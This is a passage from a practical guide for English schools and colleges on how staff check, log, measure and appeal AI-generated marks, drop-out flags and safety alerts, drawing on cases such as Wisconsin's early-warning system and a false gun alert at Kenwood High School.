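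The critics are therefore most persuasive about routine judgements, where the tool is accurate and the reviewer has no extra information. Their case is weaker when the reviewer has information the tool lacks, as the catering student's tutor does, or when the tool has a known weakness, such as undermarking the best essays. Even where overruling adds errors on average, exam rules require teachers to decide GCSE coursework marks themselves. Schools have more freedom to accept the AI's marks for practice quizzes and spend the time saved on pupils.

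### Whether the flags help at all

A correct drop-out flag helps a learner only if something useful follows, so learners might be no better off even if staff judged every flag perfectly. The best evidence on this comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 pieces of information about each middle school pupil, including test scores, absences and family income, to predict whether they would finish high school on time.

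Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the state's Dropout Early Warning System with data on more than 200,000 students. The system ranked students well by risk. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. Since most high-risk students still graduated on time, a tutor who assumed they would all be fine and dismissed every flag would usually be right, but would miss the 30% who needed help.

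The researchers tested whether the ratings improved graduation by comparing students whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for high risk. These students were very similar, but schools had more reason to help those just above it. A high-risk rating raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5% (95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise). The system may have helped, but it may also have had no effect.

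Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In one, about half of 73 schools in the American Midwest introduced an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

What schools did with the scores may partly explain this. About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at them, but the state did not prescribe how to act on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help the students received. Without such a record, researchers cannot tell whether a prediction was useless or schools ignored a useful one.

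A more radical explanation, from Perdomo and colleagues, is that Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores at all. Its school districts are highly segregated by income and race, and students' chances of graduating depended heavily on where they went to school. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's drop-outs. Once the researchers knew a student's school and district, individual details such as test scores improved the predictions only slightly. They argue that the state could have chosen whom to help just as well, and at lower cost, using information about schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be a much more practical way to improve graduation.

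The researchers warn against assuming the same is true in places with a very different population. An English college, unlike an American state, cannot send money to its five worst schools, but it can check whether most of its leavers come from a few courses. If 40 of them were on the same two courses, changing the timetable or the teaching there might do more than asking tutors to judge each flag.

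The college should also record what happened after every flag, including those the tutor rejected. For the catering student, that means noting whether her tutor made his Friday phone call, what they agreed and whether she was still enrolled in June.

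## Designing a check that lets staff disagree

The number of AI errors staff catch depends partly on how the provider organises the check. The provider decides whether staff form their own view before seeing an AI suggestion, how many suggestions they check and how long they get for each. It also decides what happens to a member of staff who disagrees, and who is told about the disagreement.

### Who judges first

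A teacher should have to enter her own mark for an essay before the software shows her the AI's, so that the AI's mark can't influence hers. If she has a mark only in her head, it can drift towards the one on the screen. The AI then serves as a second marker, and the school can ask her to look again at any essay where the two marks differ by more than, say, three out of 40. This will turn up some of her own slips as well as the AI's. If 27 of 180 essays differ by that much, re-reading them at four minutes each adds nearly two hours. She should go back to the essay each time rather than average the two marks, because a 30 from her and a 22 from the AI are not enough reason to think the essay is worth 26.

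This order saves little time, except on writing comments, and the small trial with trainee teachers found no clear gain in accuracy. Its main advantage may be that it leaves two separate marks for each essay, so the school can see where the teacher and the tool disagree.

It is quicker for the AI to mark first and the teacher to review its marks. This approach suits comments on practice work, where the pupil can ask about odd advice and a mistake does little harm. With alerts, staff have to see the AI suggestion first, because otherwise they often would not be looking.

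A tutor can combine his own judgement with a tool's drop-out flags by writing down the learners he is worried about before he opens the tool's Monday list. This takes a couple of minutes. Anyone on his list but not on the tool's is a learner the tool may have missed.

### How much to check, and how many reviewers

Under the exam rules and the ICO's draft guidance, spot checks are not enough for coursework marks or other significant decisions. They are for work with less at stake, such as practice essays whose marks only guide revision.

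Checking a random sample helps a school judge the tool but does little for pupils outside the sample. Suppose the AI has marked 180 practice essays, 18 of them wrongly, and a teacher reads 30 chosen at random. She will come across about three of the wrong marks, and the other 15 or so will go back to pupils uncorrected. Finding no wrong marks in the sample is also only weak evidence that the rest are right. If nine of the 180 marks were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about one time in five. The department should therefore decide beforehand how it will act on the result, for instance that a teacher will read the remaining essays if two marks in the sample are wrong.

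Checking only the essays near a grade boundary focuses the teacher's time where a small error would change the grade. But the AI's mark then determines which essays the teacher reads. If the AI gives an outstanding essay a middling mark that isn't near a boundary, nobody will read it. Adding a random sample can catch some of these errors. If 40 of the 180 essays are within two marks of a boundary, the teacher could read those and 20 others chosen at random.

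A second reviewer doubles the staff time spent on checking and may add less than leaders expect. If two people each independently missed 20% of errors, only 4% would get past both. But an error that looks plausible to one teacher will often look plausible to another, especially if both have seen the same AI mark. Each may also take less care because the other is checking too. The second reviewer is most useful if they don't know what the first decided.

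A provider can also use a second reviewer only for the decision that would do more harm if wrong. With safeguarding alerts, that is usually a dismissal, so a deputy could recheck the alerts the safeguarding lead has marked as false. With AI-writing detection, it is the accusation, so two people should agree before anyone accuses a student.

| AI suggestion | When staff see it | What they check | Reviewers |
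|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Straight away | A random sample, and anything a pupil queries | One |
| Mock marks that decide sets | After the teacher enters her own mark | Every essay | One, with a colleague for large differences |
| Coursework marks | After the teacher enters her own mark | Every piece of work | One, plus the school's usual moderation |
| Drop-out flags | After the tutor lists his own concerns | Every flag, and some learners without one | One |
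| Safeguarding alerts | At once | Every alert | One, with a second for dismissals |
| AI-writing detection | After the teacher has read the work | Every result that could lead to an accusation | Two |

### The time budget

Suppose an English department has 180 mock exam essays, and a teacher takes six minutes to read one, mark it and write comments. That is 18 hours of work. With a tool that proposes a mark and drafts the comments, she still needs about four minutes to read each essay in full and decide whether the mark is right, so the job takes 12 hours and the tool saves six. If the head has promised staff that marking will now take two hours, she has 40 seconds per essay instead of the four minutes she needs.

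At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, she would read 160 words in that time, perhaps the first two paragraphs. She could see that the comments were polite and that the mark was about what she expected from the pupil. If the pupil had suddenly improved, a mark that was too low would therefore look normal. Ten of the 16 hours the head thinks the tool has saved come from less time spent reading.

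Leaders can find out what a proper check costs before they promise anything, by timing three teachers on ten essays each. If the answer is 12 hours and the department has only two, they have several options:

- **Use AI for fewer things.** They can keep the uses that still save time after a full check, and drop those where checking takes as long as doing the work.
- **Check a sample.** Reading 60 of the 180 essays takes four hours. This is open to them only if the marks don't decide anything important.
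- **Protect the time.** Twelve hours could go into the timetable as four hours a week for three weeks, which may mean paying for cover.

They could also tell staff that the tool saves six hours, which is still worth having.

False alarms also take up time. Baltimore's city schools screen pupils for weapons at the entrances of 27 high schools, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Officials said at a hearing that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% set off an alert, nearly always because of something like a laptop or a drinks can. That is about 155 alerts per school, which would take around 80 minutes of staff time every morning if each took 30 seconds to check. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing. A less sensitive setting would reduce the work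 but might let a weapon through.

### Making it safe to disagree

A teacher with enough time may still accept a mark she doubts if she is unsure whether she is allowed to change it. The provider should put her authority in writing, next to the tool if possible. For the tutors at the catering student's college, it could read:

> You may change or reject any flag without asking anyone first, by picking a reason from the list or writing one line. If you are unsure, you can ask Joanne Reid, who will reply the same day, and nothing goes out until she does. We will not hold a decision against you for differing from the tool's or for turning out badly, as long as you looked at the evidence and had a reason.

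A one-line reason is enough, because a long form would push tutors towards accepting flags. The college could ask for one line whether tutors accept or reject a flag. The reason should also be short to protect privacy. "Absences explained, phoning Friday" gives a colleague what they need to know without recording the mother's illness in another system.

Asking Joanne Reid is optional, which makes it escalation rather than approval. Tutors need someone to go to when they can't decide, when a colleague disagrees with them or when the same wrong flag keeps coming back. Escalation should have a time limit, and the suggestion should stay on hold in the meantime. Safeguarding alerts need a different rule. A class teacher who thinks an alert is false should tell the safeguarding lead why, but should not be able to dismiss it alone.

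Protecting staff from blame is hard because leaders usually look into a decision only after something has gone wrong. If a tutor clears a flag in November and the learner leaves in March, the fair test is whether he acted reasonably on what he knew in November. He passes if he checked her absences and rang her, but not if he cleared sixty flags in a minute. Leaders should apply the same test to a tutor who accepted a wrong flag, since otherwise agreeing with the tool will always be the safer choice. They should also avoid ranking staff by how often they overrule the tool, because a tutor whose learners have complicated lives may have good reason to overrule it more often.

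### Training on wrong outputs

The Chiltern Learning Trust and the Chartered College of Teaching developed the Department for Education's free training modules for school and college staff. The second module, *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025), which the department updated in May 2026 for the new school year, covers how to use a generative AI tool and why staff should check its output. In the *Module 2 transcript*, the presenter advises staff to compare AI output with trusted sources such as curriculum plans, national curriculum documents and exam board specifications. The presenter also warns about hallucinations, where AI makes up misleading or inaccurate content, and refers staff to module 4 for the FACTS framework, a guide to getting better results and always checking them.

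The Department for Education's contents list shows that the third module has a video on evaluating AI output and another that covers *cognitive offloading*, which means letting a tool do one's thinking. Staff can then take a free certified assessment based on the materials, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Safe and effective use of AI in education*.

Comparing output with a trusted source works well for lesson materials. If an AI-generated worksheet includes a poem that isn't on the exam board's list, a teacher can find out in a minute. The comparison helps less with marks, because a teacher using the mark scheme must still judge how good the argument is. Nor can a tutor look up whether a student is about to leave. The modules are also about generative AI, so they may not prepare tutors to question a drop-out score.

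An hour's practice on the provider's own tool would also help. Staff could review ten AI suggestions, some of them wrong, without knowing how many. The mistakes should be plausible, because someone who has practised only on invented book titles will look for those and may approve a mark that is four points too low for an excellent essay. Most of the ten should be right, so that nobody does well by changing everything. For a drop-out tool, the set should include a struggling learner whom the tool did not flag. Staff should make their corrections in the software, then discuss how they spotted the errors and which correct suggestions they changed.

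### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School near Baltimore, was waiting with friends for a lift home from football practice. He had a packet of crisps. Omnilert's software, which searches images from the school district's security cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. About 20 minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

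According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), staff had overruled the alert long before the police arrived.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04pm | Omnilert issued the alert for review. |
| 7.05 to 7.06pm | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
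| 7.17pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. As it was after school hours, he called the local police station. |
| 7.23pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Omnilert's staff had reviewed the picture before the district did. According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, a company spokesperson said that it closely resembled a gun and that staff had verified it and forwarded it to the district within seconds. The district's reviewers corrected the company's mistake within about two minutes.

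Under the district's procedure, only its trained safety staff could validate or cancel an alert, and they would notify the police. Principals and other staff received alerts and cancellations for information only. But the principal received a picture of what might be a gun at her school, and she could call a police officer.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why she did so after the cancellation. The local news site The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message on her phone, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation message only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already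 cleared the school grounds.

The students dispute how innocent this was. They sued the school board, the county, Omnilert and several officials in November 2026, alleging that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, their lawyer says that she overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the principal didn't know about the cancellation, communication failed, but if she knew and disagreed, the district needed a rule for that, such as ringing the safety director before anyone rang the police. The district has since told administrators to take concerns directly to its executive director of school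 safety or executive director of schools.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert was notified when staff cancelled it, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The students also say that the original recipients got an automatic notice. The notice therefore probably went to the principal's phone, but she still acted on the alert. Police also went to the school, even though ten of the fifteen people who received the alert worked for the police department, as did one of the three people who cancelled it. The officers were responding to a phone call from someone who was relying on the original alert.

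An override has to reach everyone who received the alert, and anyone they have since told, in a form they will notice. Updating the original link so that it opens with the word "Cancelled", the time and the reviewer's name would be safer than sending a second text message. Staff should share the link rather than a screenshot, because a screenshot won't update. Anyone who could set off a serious response should also have to ring the reviewer first, unless they can see the danger themselves.

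The district could also have sent the alert to fewer people. The Inspector General recommended that it review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and hold training twice a year. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. Training matters because alerts are normally cancelled. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 needed the police, according to the Inspector General. The students count the rest as false positives, although some could have been real guns that posed no threat, such as a police officer's.

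VOLT AI, a rival company, claims to avoid the problem by having a person confirm each alert before it goes to a school or the emergency services, according to The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*. WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026) reports that the reviewer can replay a few seconds before and after the image. It also reports that the company's chief executive said its system would never make the Kenwood mistake, but this is a supplier's promise made before a trial. Omnilert's staff also checked the picture before the alert went out and thought it showed a gun. More video might have helped them, but it would not guarantee a correct answer.

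Holding an alert back until someone has checked it delays the warning if the gun is real, and Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. A compromise would send the alert only to the trained reviewers at first, and to everyone else if none of them has responded within two minutes. At Kenwood the reviewers finished in about that time, so with this rule the principal might never have seen the picture.

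English schools are unlikely to have gun detectors, but a false safeguarding alert can spread in the same way. Suppose the software sends an alert to the safeguarding lead, the head of year and a form tutor. The lead opens the pupil's full message, sees that it quotes *Macbeth* and marks the alert as false. By then, the form tutor has read the original alert on his phone and rung the pupil's father. A school can rehearse this by sending an alert using a test account, having the safeguarding lead cancel it, and asking each recipient ten minutes later what they would do next.

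## Recording corrections and measuring whether checks work

When Martin Pike, the catering student's tutor, clears her flag, the college needs a record of what he did and why. A log of these decisions lets the college explain any of them months later. It also provides only some of the figures needed to work out how many of a tool's errors staff catch.

### What goes in the log

In the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit advice, the regulator asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. A log of overrides alone would leave out every tutor who checked a flag carefully and agreed with it. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions asks for a record of the part a person took in the decision, which covers agreement too. For each suggestion with real consequences, the log should therefore show:

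- the tool and its version
- the suggestion, as staff first saw it
- the final decision
- the decision-maker
- the time
- the reason, if the decision-maker changed the suggestion

Software can fill in everything except the reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also documenting a reason for agreeing with the AI. That is sensible for a drop-out flag or an accusation of cheating, but a teacher who has to do it for each of 170 essay marks will soon paste in the same reason every time.

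This is the entry for the catering student's flag, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Learner | 20417 (the college's own number) |
| Tool and version | Early-warning module 4.2, model updated 1 September 2026 |
| AI suggestion | High risk, score 81 out of 100. Attendance meeting and letter home. |
| Flag appeared | Monday 23 November 2026, 8.05am |
| Tutor opened it | 10.31am |
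| Tutor decided | 10.40am |
| Decision | Overruled. No meeting or letter. |
| Decision-maker | Martin Pike, personal tutor |
| Reason | Absences explained, phoning Friday |
| Follow-up | Phoned 27 November. She is keeping to her new coursework dates. Check enrolment in June 2027. |

Without the version, the college could not tell which flags came before a change of model and which came after.

Low-stakes uses don't need entries like this. If a school logged every AI comment on a weekly spelling quiz, it would collect thousands of rows that nobody reads, along with a lot of data about children. For quizzes and newsletters, noting the faults people report is enough. The school should start logging if the results begin to matter, for example if practice essays begin to count towards predicted grades.

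### Privacy, for learners and for staff

The draft chapter *What else do we need to consider?* (ICO, 2026) tells organisations to choose suitable retention periods and keep them under review, but does not specify how long they should be. The practical limit is how long someone could still challenge the decision. A college could keep full entries until the end of the following academic year, or longer if a complaint is open, then delete names and learner numbers and keep only the totals.

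Reasons in the log should be as short as Martin Pike's. The student can request a copy of her data, so tutors should write only what they would be comfortable letting her read.

The log also records how staff work. It shows that Martin Pike spent nine minutes on one flag, and it might show that he spent 40 seconds on the next. Staff may reasonably worry that a manager will use those figures in an appraisal. But a provider can't promise never to look at individuals. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the AI.

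Both are possible if leaders normally see figures for a whole team, and one named person, who is not the tutor's line manager, can look at individual entries when something in the team's figures needs explaining. The provider should put this in writing and discuss it with union representatives before the logging starts. The first step after an odd pattern should be a conversation, because forty seconds may have been enough for a tutor who had spoken to that learner an hour earlier.

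Review times are more useful for a team. In an undated audit toolkit, the ICO looks for a documented analysis of how long a meaningful review takes. If a department has worked out that reviewing an essay takes four minutes but its typical review lasts 30 seconds, the teachers probably have too many essays to review. Long times are weaker evidence of care, because a teacher may have left the essay open while doing something else.

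### Why the override rate proves nothing alone

If teachers in an academy trust overrule 3% of a tool's marks, the tool may make few errors, or the teachers may rarely check them. To tell which, someone has to find out how many of the marks were wrong. A rate of zero is easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight in software development, argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

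The trust can do this with a blind re-check. It draws 100 essays at random from all 1,000 that the tool marked, including any whose marks teachers changed. An experienced teacher marks clean copies without seeing the tool's mark or the first teacher's. The trust then compares her marks with the tool's original ones.

The trust must first decide what counts as wrong. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a research paper from Ofqual, notes that some answers have a range of legitimate marks, and that closeness to a senior examiner's mark is then better described as agreement than as accuracy. The trust could count an AI mark as wrong if it differs from the re-marker's by more than three marks out of 40. The re-marker will make mistakes too. If her mark is off by that much on 3% of the essays that the tool marked correctly, two or three of the "errors" in a sample of 100 will be hers. A second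 teacher should therefore settle the differences, again without knowing whose mark is whose.

In this example, teachers overruled 30 of the 1,000 marks. The trust had all 30 re-marked and found that 24 were wrong. Of the 100 marks drawn at random, 12 were wrong. The 95% interval around that 12%, the range of true error rates reasonably consistent with the sample, is about 7% to 20%.

| | Best estimate | Given the interval |
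|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI marks among the 1,000 | 120 | 70 to 200 |
| Wrong marks that teachers overruled | 24 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 12% to 34% |
| Wrong marks that teachers left | 96 | 46 to 176 |

So the teachers caught about one error in five. If the tool had made only 25 errors, the same log of 30 overrules, 24 of them justified, would have meant a catch rate of 96%.

Teachers wrongly changed six of about 880 right marks, or 0.7%. These changes count against the check too, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes good oversight as stepping in on wrong outputs while trusting the right ones. But they were rare, so the teachers' main problem was failing to catch errors.

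A larger sample would narrow the range, but halving it takes roughly four times as many essays, and re-marking 100 essays at six minutes each already takes ten hours. The trust doesn't need that precision here, because even 34% is a poor catch rate.

Another method is to sample only the marks that teachers accepted, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests for detecting rubber-stamping. If 10 of 100 sampled marks were wrong, that would imply 97 missed errors among all 970 accepted marks. Adding the 24 errors that teachers caught gives 121 in total, and again a catch rate of about 20%. If the trust applied the error rate among accepted marks to all 1,000 marks, it would leave out most of the errors that teachers had caught and overestimate the catch rate.

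Drop-out flags are harder to re-check because nobody knows in November who will leave. Even in June, a flag may look wrong only because the tutor rang the learner and she stayed. A second tutor can read the learner's file without the score and judge whether she needs help now. The file should leave out anything the first tutor wrote after seeing the flag.

The college's checks should include learners the tool did not flag. Suppose a tutor reads 50 files drawn at random from 1,700 unflagged learners and finds two who need help. That suggests about 68 of the 1,700 need help, although the true number could be from about 20 to 230. This estimate is too rough to use in a target, but the college now phones those two learners and knows that it can't rely on the tool's list alone.

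### Seeded errors

A blind re-check may take weeks to give a result. With seeded errors, the provider already knows where the mistakes are, so it can count on the same day how many of them staff found.

Exam boards have tested their examiners in a similar way for years. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that, before on-screen marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a mark for each. The board mixes these "seeds" at random into the real marking, and examiners do not know which they are. If an examiner's mark is very different from the agreed one, the board may pause her marking for retraining or stop it altogether. It may also check and correct the marks she has already given.

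*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), an Ofqual study of four exam boards, puts the typical share of seeds at about 5% of an examiner's work. *Marking of examination scripts*, from the Welsh exam board WJEC, describes examiners marking eight seeds for each question.

The boards show examiners real answers with no marks on them. A school that copies this to test teachers who review AI marks has to add wrong marks, because the test is whether the teachers notice them. The boards' practice is a good precedent for testing professionals without telling them which items are the test, but it doesn't show that planting false marks is harmless.

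#### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose a teacher catches all ten seeded errors in a test. If her true catch rate were only 74%, she would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore shows only that she catches at least about 74% of such errors. Showing a higher rate would take many more seeded errors.

| Catch rate to support | Seeds needed if staff catch them all | Seeds needed if they miss one |
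|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

If seeds make up 5% of the essays a teacher reviews, she would have to review 1,180 essays to see 59 seeds. A department can reach that number by pooling its teachers' results, but the pooled figure describes the team, so the department could miss one teacher who never checks when five others do.

Small tests are much better at revealing a bad check than at certifying a good one. If teachers caught 90% of errors, they would miss five or more of ten seeded errors in fewer than two of every thousand tests. A head of department who sees that result can act on it without waiting for another 49 seeded errors.

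#### Choosing the errors

Results also depend on which mistakes the school plants. In the exam boards' 2015 data, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark to nearly 95% of physics seeds (answers whose mark had already been agreed), but most physics questions were worth six marks or fewer and had fairly objective answers. Agreement fell as questions carried more marks. Rhead and colleagues warn that easy seeds make marking look better than it is, and too many hard ones make it look worse. They also note that an agreed mark can be wrong, and that examiners may recognise a seed they have met before.

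The best source of seeded errors is the tool's own past errors, found by blind re-checks. If the tool tends to undermark outstanding essays, some seeds should be outstanding essays with marks that are too low. To make new seeds, the school can borrow from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for testing judgement of AI output in science. It starts with a verified answer and introduces a single known error, so that nobody can dispute what the reviewer should have found.

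Seeding errors may also improve the checking it measures, because people look harder when errors are more common. A school that seeds errors in only one week of the year will probably see better checking that week than in the other 38. Seeding a few errors in every round of marking gives a more accurate measure.

#### Keeping false marks away from learners

The ICO's toolkit looks for "mystery shopping", in which reviewers get deliberately misleading data and should disagree with the AI. *Human review* lists such exercises as an option, so no school has to run them. One that does must make sure that no pupil ever receives a planted mark. At exam boards, the mark an examiner gives to a seed does not count towards the student's result, because the agreed mark already stands. A school can get the same protection with a few rules:

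- **Use old or invented work.** Essays from an earlier year, typed out without names and entered under test accounts, have no current pupil waiting for a mark.
- **Block the exits.** IT staff check that the test accounts cannot send anything to the school's records or the parents' app, including through overnight transfers.
- **Count them in and out.** One person keeps the list of seeds. If nine went in, that person removes nine before anyone releases the real marks.
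- **Tell staff about the practice.** They should know that seeding happens and why, but not which essays are seeds. Anyone who misses one should hear about it soon, in private.

Nine seeds add 36 minutes to a batch of 180 essays at four minutes each, and the timetable should allow for that.

Some false suggestions are too risky to plant secretly. A false safeguarding alert could take the safeguarding lead away from a child in danger, so schools should use announced drills instead. A false drop-out flag on a real learner could lead a tutor to ring the family about a problem that doesn't exist. Training sessions on a test copy of the system are safer for both kinds of suggestion, although staff will be more alert than usual.

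### Comparing groups of learners

A tool can work well on average but badly for some learners. Ofqual (2026) warns that AI marking systems can repeat or amplify biases in their training data. A provider should compare how often the tool makes errors, and how often staff catch them, across groups such as disabled learners, those still learning English, and boys and girls. It should also check whether the wrong marks are too high or too low. Suppose 12% of marks are wrong in each of two groups. If the wrong marks are too high as often as too low in the first group, but nearly always too low in the second, the second group has been treated unfairly.

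The staff's decisions need the same comparison, because teachers may raise the marks of only one of two groups that the tool undermarks equally.

The data manager can link group information to the log for this analysis and then remove it. Tutors do not need to see a learner's ethnicity or disability next to a flag just because the college is checking for bias.

The main difficulty is small sample size. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 essays came from pupils who are still learning English. A random sample of 100 would contain about six of them. If one of the six had a wrong mark, the estimated error rate for the group would be 17%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 56%. The tool could be more accurate for these pupils than for everyone else, or it could mark half of their essays wrongly.

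To have an 80% chance of detecting that a tool gets 20% of marks wrong for one group and 10% for another, a provider would need to re-check about 200 marks from each group. A school with 60 pupils in one of the groups can't do that in one round of marking, but a trust with 12 similar schools could. Re-marking the 400 essays would take 40 hours, or a little over three hours per school.

Schools can combine their results only if they record them in the same way. Ofqual's *Quality of marking* (2021) sets out the format exam boards use to submit their marking checks. Each mark has its own row, with 23 columns that include an anonymised candidate number, both marks, the time, the examiner's ID, the final mark and the tolerance. Boards must flag and explain missing values. A trust could manage with about ten columns, as long as it added the tool's version and every school used the same definition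 of a wrong mark.

Suppliers could pool data from hundreds of schools, and they already hold the AI's original suggestions. They usually don't know which marks were wrong or which groups the pupils belong to, so schools would have to send them this information. Totals are safer to share than individual pupils' records, though a total of two disabled pupils in a small school may still identify them. Suppliers also have an interest in a good result, so schools should insist on agreeing the method beforehand and seeing every school's figures.

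*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, such as whether a stop button exists, with tests of whether people detect and override bad outputs. Such tests need considerable expertise in running studies, as well as data. A trust's data team or a nearby university could design one test for many schools to use. A training company with 40 learners that can't join a group will never have reliable figures of its own, which is a reason to keep AI out of its more serious decisions or have staff judge every case first.

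How often to compare depends on how much new data there is. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review them for bias every month. A school that runs mock exams twice a year would learn more by comparing after each round and adding the results together, if the tool had not changed in between.

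### Which result should trigger which action

Leaders should decide how they will respond to results before they see them, since it is easy to explain away a bad figure from a tool that everyone likes. The ICO's toolkit includes a check for clear limits above which an organisation stops using a system. The limits should reflect what staff achieve without AI. If a blind re-check of 100 marks that teachers gave on their own finds nine wrong, an error limit of 3% for the tool and its reviewers together would be unrealistic.

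| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| One teacher misses several seeds that colleagues catch | **Retrain staff.** Go through the missed errors with her, and have a colleague re-mark her recent essays. |
| The whole team misses many errors, or reviews take far less time than a proper check needs | **Change the check.** Have teachers enter their own marks first, or give each of them fewer essays. |
| Teachers make more right marks wrong than wrong marks right | **Change the check.** Allow a change only if the teacher can point to the reason in the pupil's work. |
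| Errors cluster in one kind of work or one group of learners | **Restrict the tool.** Stop using it for that kind of work, for everyone. |
| Too many errors remain after the school has changed the check, or one error does serious harm | **Stop using it.** Go back to marking by hand, at least until the school understands the cause. |

When a tool's errors cluster in one group of pupils, it is usually better to stop using it for that task altogether. Keeping it for everyone else would mean separating pupils by disability or first language for marking, which would create a new problem.

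If the true figure could be on either side of the limit, the provider should re-check more work before acting, unless waiting could harm someone. There is no such doubt in the worked example, where the whole team's catch rate is between 12% and 34%. The team needs a different check, and retraining alone would probably not be enough. The trust also has to deal with the 1,000 marks it has already given. Its sample identified 12 wrong marks, but most of the other errors are still unidentified. If the marks were used to place pupils in sets, teachers should re-mark every essay they have not yet re-marked.

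One good result doesn't show that a check will keep working. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their previous habits. Teachers' habits may change too, so a trust that introduces a new check in November should measure it again in March.

Staff can realistically stop using an AI tool only if they have another way to do the work. *Human review* suggests agreeing a fallback, such as manual processing, and how long to use it while developers fix the fault. For the English department with 180 mock essays, marking by hand takes 18 hours instead of 12, so the department has to plan who will do the extra six hours and which of their lessons or duties someone else will cover.

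## Complaints, appeals and putting errors right

No check catches every AI error, and the learner, a parent or a teacher who knows the learner's work often notices the ones that were missed. They need to know that AI played a part in the decision and to have someone review it afresh. If they are right, the provider also has to find out who else received the same wrong result.

### What people need to be told

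A student can't question an AI tool's mark if she thinks her teacher came up with it. The UK's statutory safeguards apply only when software makes the decision alone, so when staff review AI suggestions, it is up to the provider to tell students about them. A short note on the mark sheet is enough: "An AI tool suggested a mark. Your teacher read your work and decided the mark. You can ask for a review until 26 April."

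An accusation of cheating calls for much more. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints about universities in England and Wales. In its *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct, the OIA expects the university to tell the student in writing which rule she may have broken and why it thinks so, and to give her all the relevant evidence, including any detector's report, in time to respond. It is up to the university to prove that she cheated. A school that suspects a 15-year-old of using a chatbot could sensibly do the same.

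Staff can challenge decisions too. A teacher who thinks a tool is wrong about her pupils can raise this with the person who has the power to pause the tool. If leaders ignore a fault that breaks the law, whistleblowing law may protect her when she reports it to a regulator. If the AI suggestion is about her, such as a rating of a lesson she recorded, she has the same data protection rights as a learner and can also raise a grievance.

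### Who should reconsider the decision

Ofqual sets rules on who may decide an appeal at exam boards and other organisations that award qualifications. The people deciding must have the right expertise and no personal interest in the outcome, and someone with no connection to the organisation must take part in the final decision. These rules do not bind schools, but the reason for them applies to any provider. FE Week's *WJEC exam board fined £350k over wrong GCSE results* reports that half of the fine was for allowing assessors to review 3,926 exam papers that they had at least partly marked. One student's grade went up after an independent review.

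A reviewer who starts from the AI's mark is not independent either, even if she is new to the essay, because she may stay too close to that mark, as the Greek teachers did. Running the essay through the tool again is no better, because a faulty tool will probably repeat its mistake, and if it gives a different mark, nobody knows which one is right. The reviewer should do a blind re-check and only then look at the AI suggestion, to find out what went wrong.

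### One appeal from request to reply

Under JCQ's rules, a school must tell students their coursework marks before it submits the marks to the exam board, and must let them ask for a review by a teacher who had no part in marking their work. In this invented example, Leila Haddad has received 24 out of 40 for her A-level history coursework. An AI tool suggested that mark, and her teacher saw it before reading the essay and deciding on the same one.

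| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 19 April | The school gives Leila her mark and the deadline for requesting a review. |
| Tuesday 20 April | She asks for her essay, the mark scheme, her teacher's comments and the AI's suggestion. The exams officer sends them the next day and warns her that a review can lower a mark. |
| Monday 26 April | She asks for a review, because the comments ignore the four pages in which she compares two historians. |
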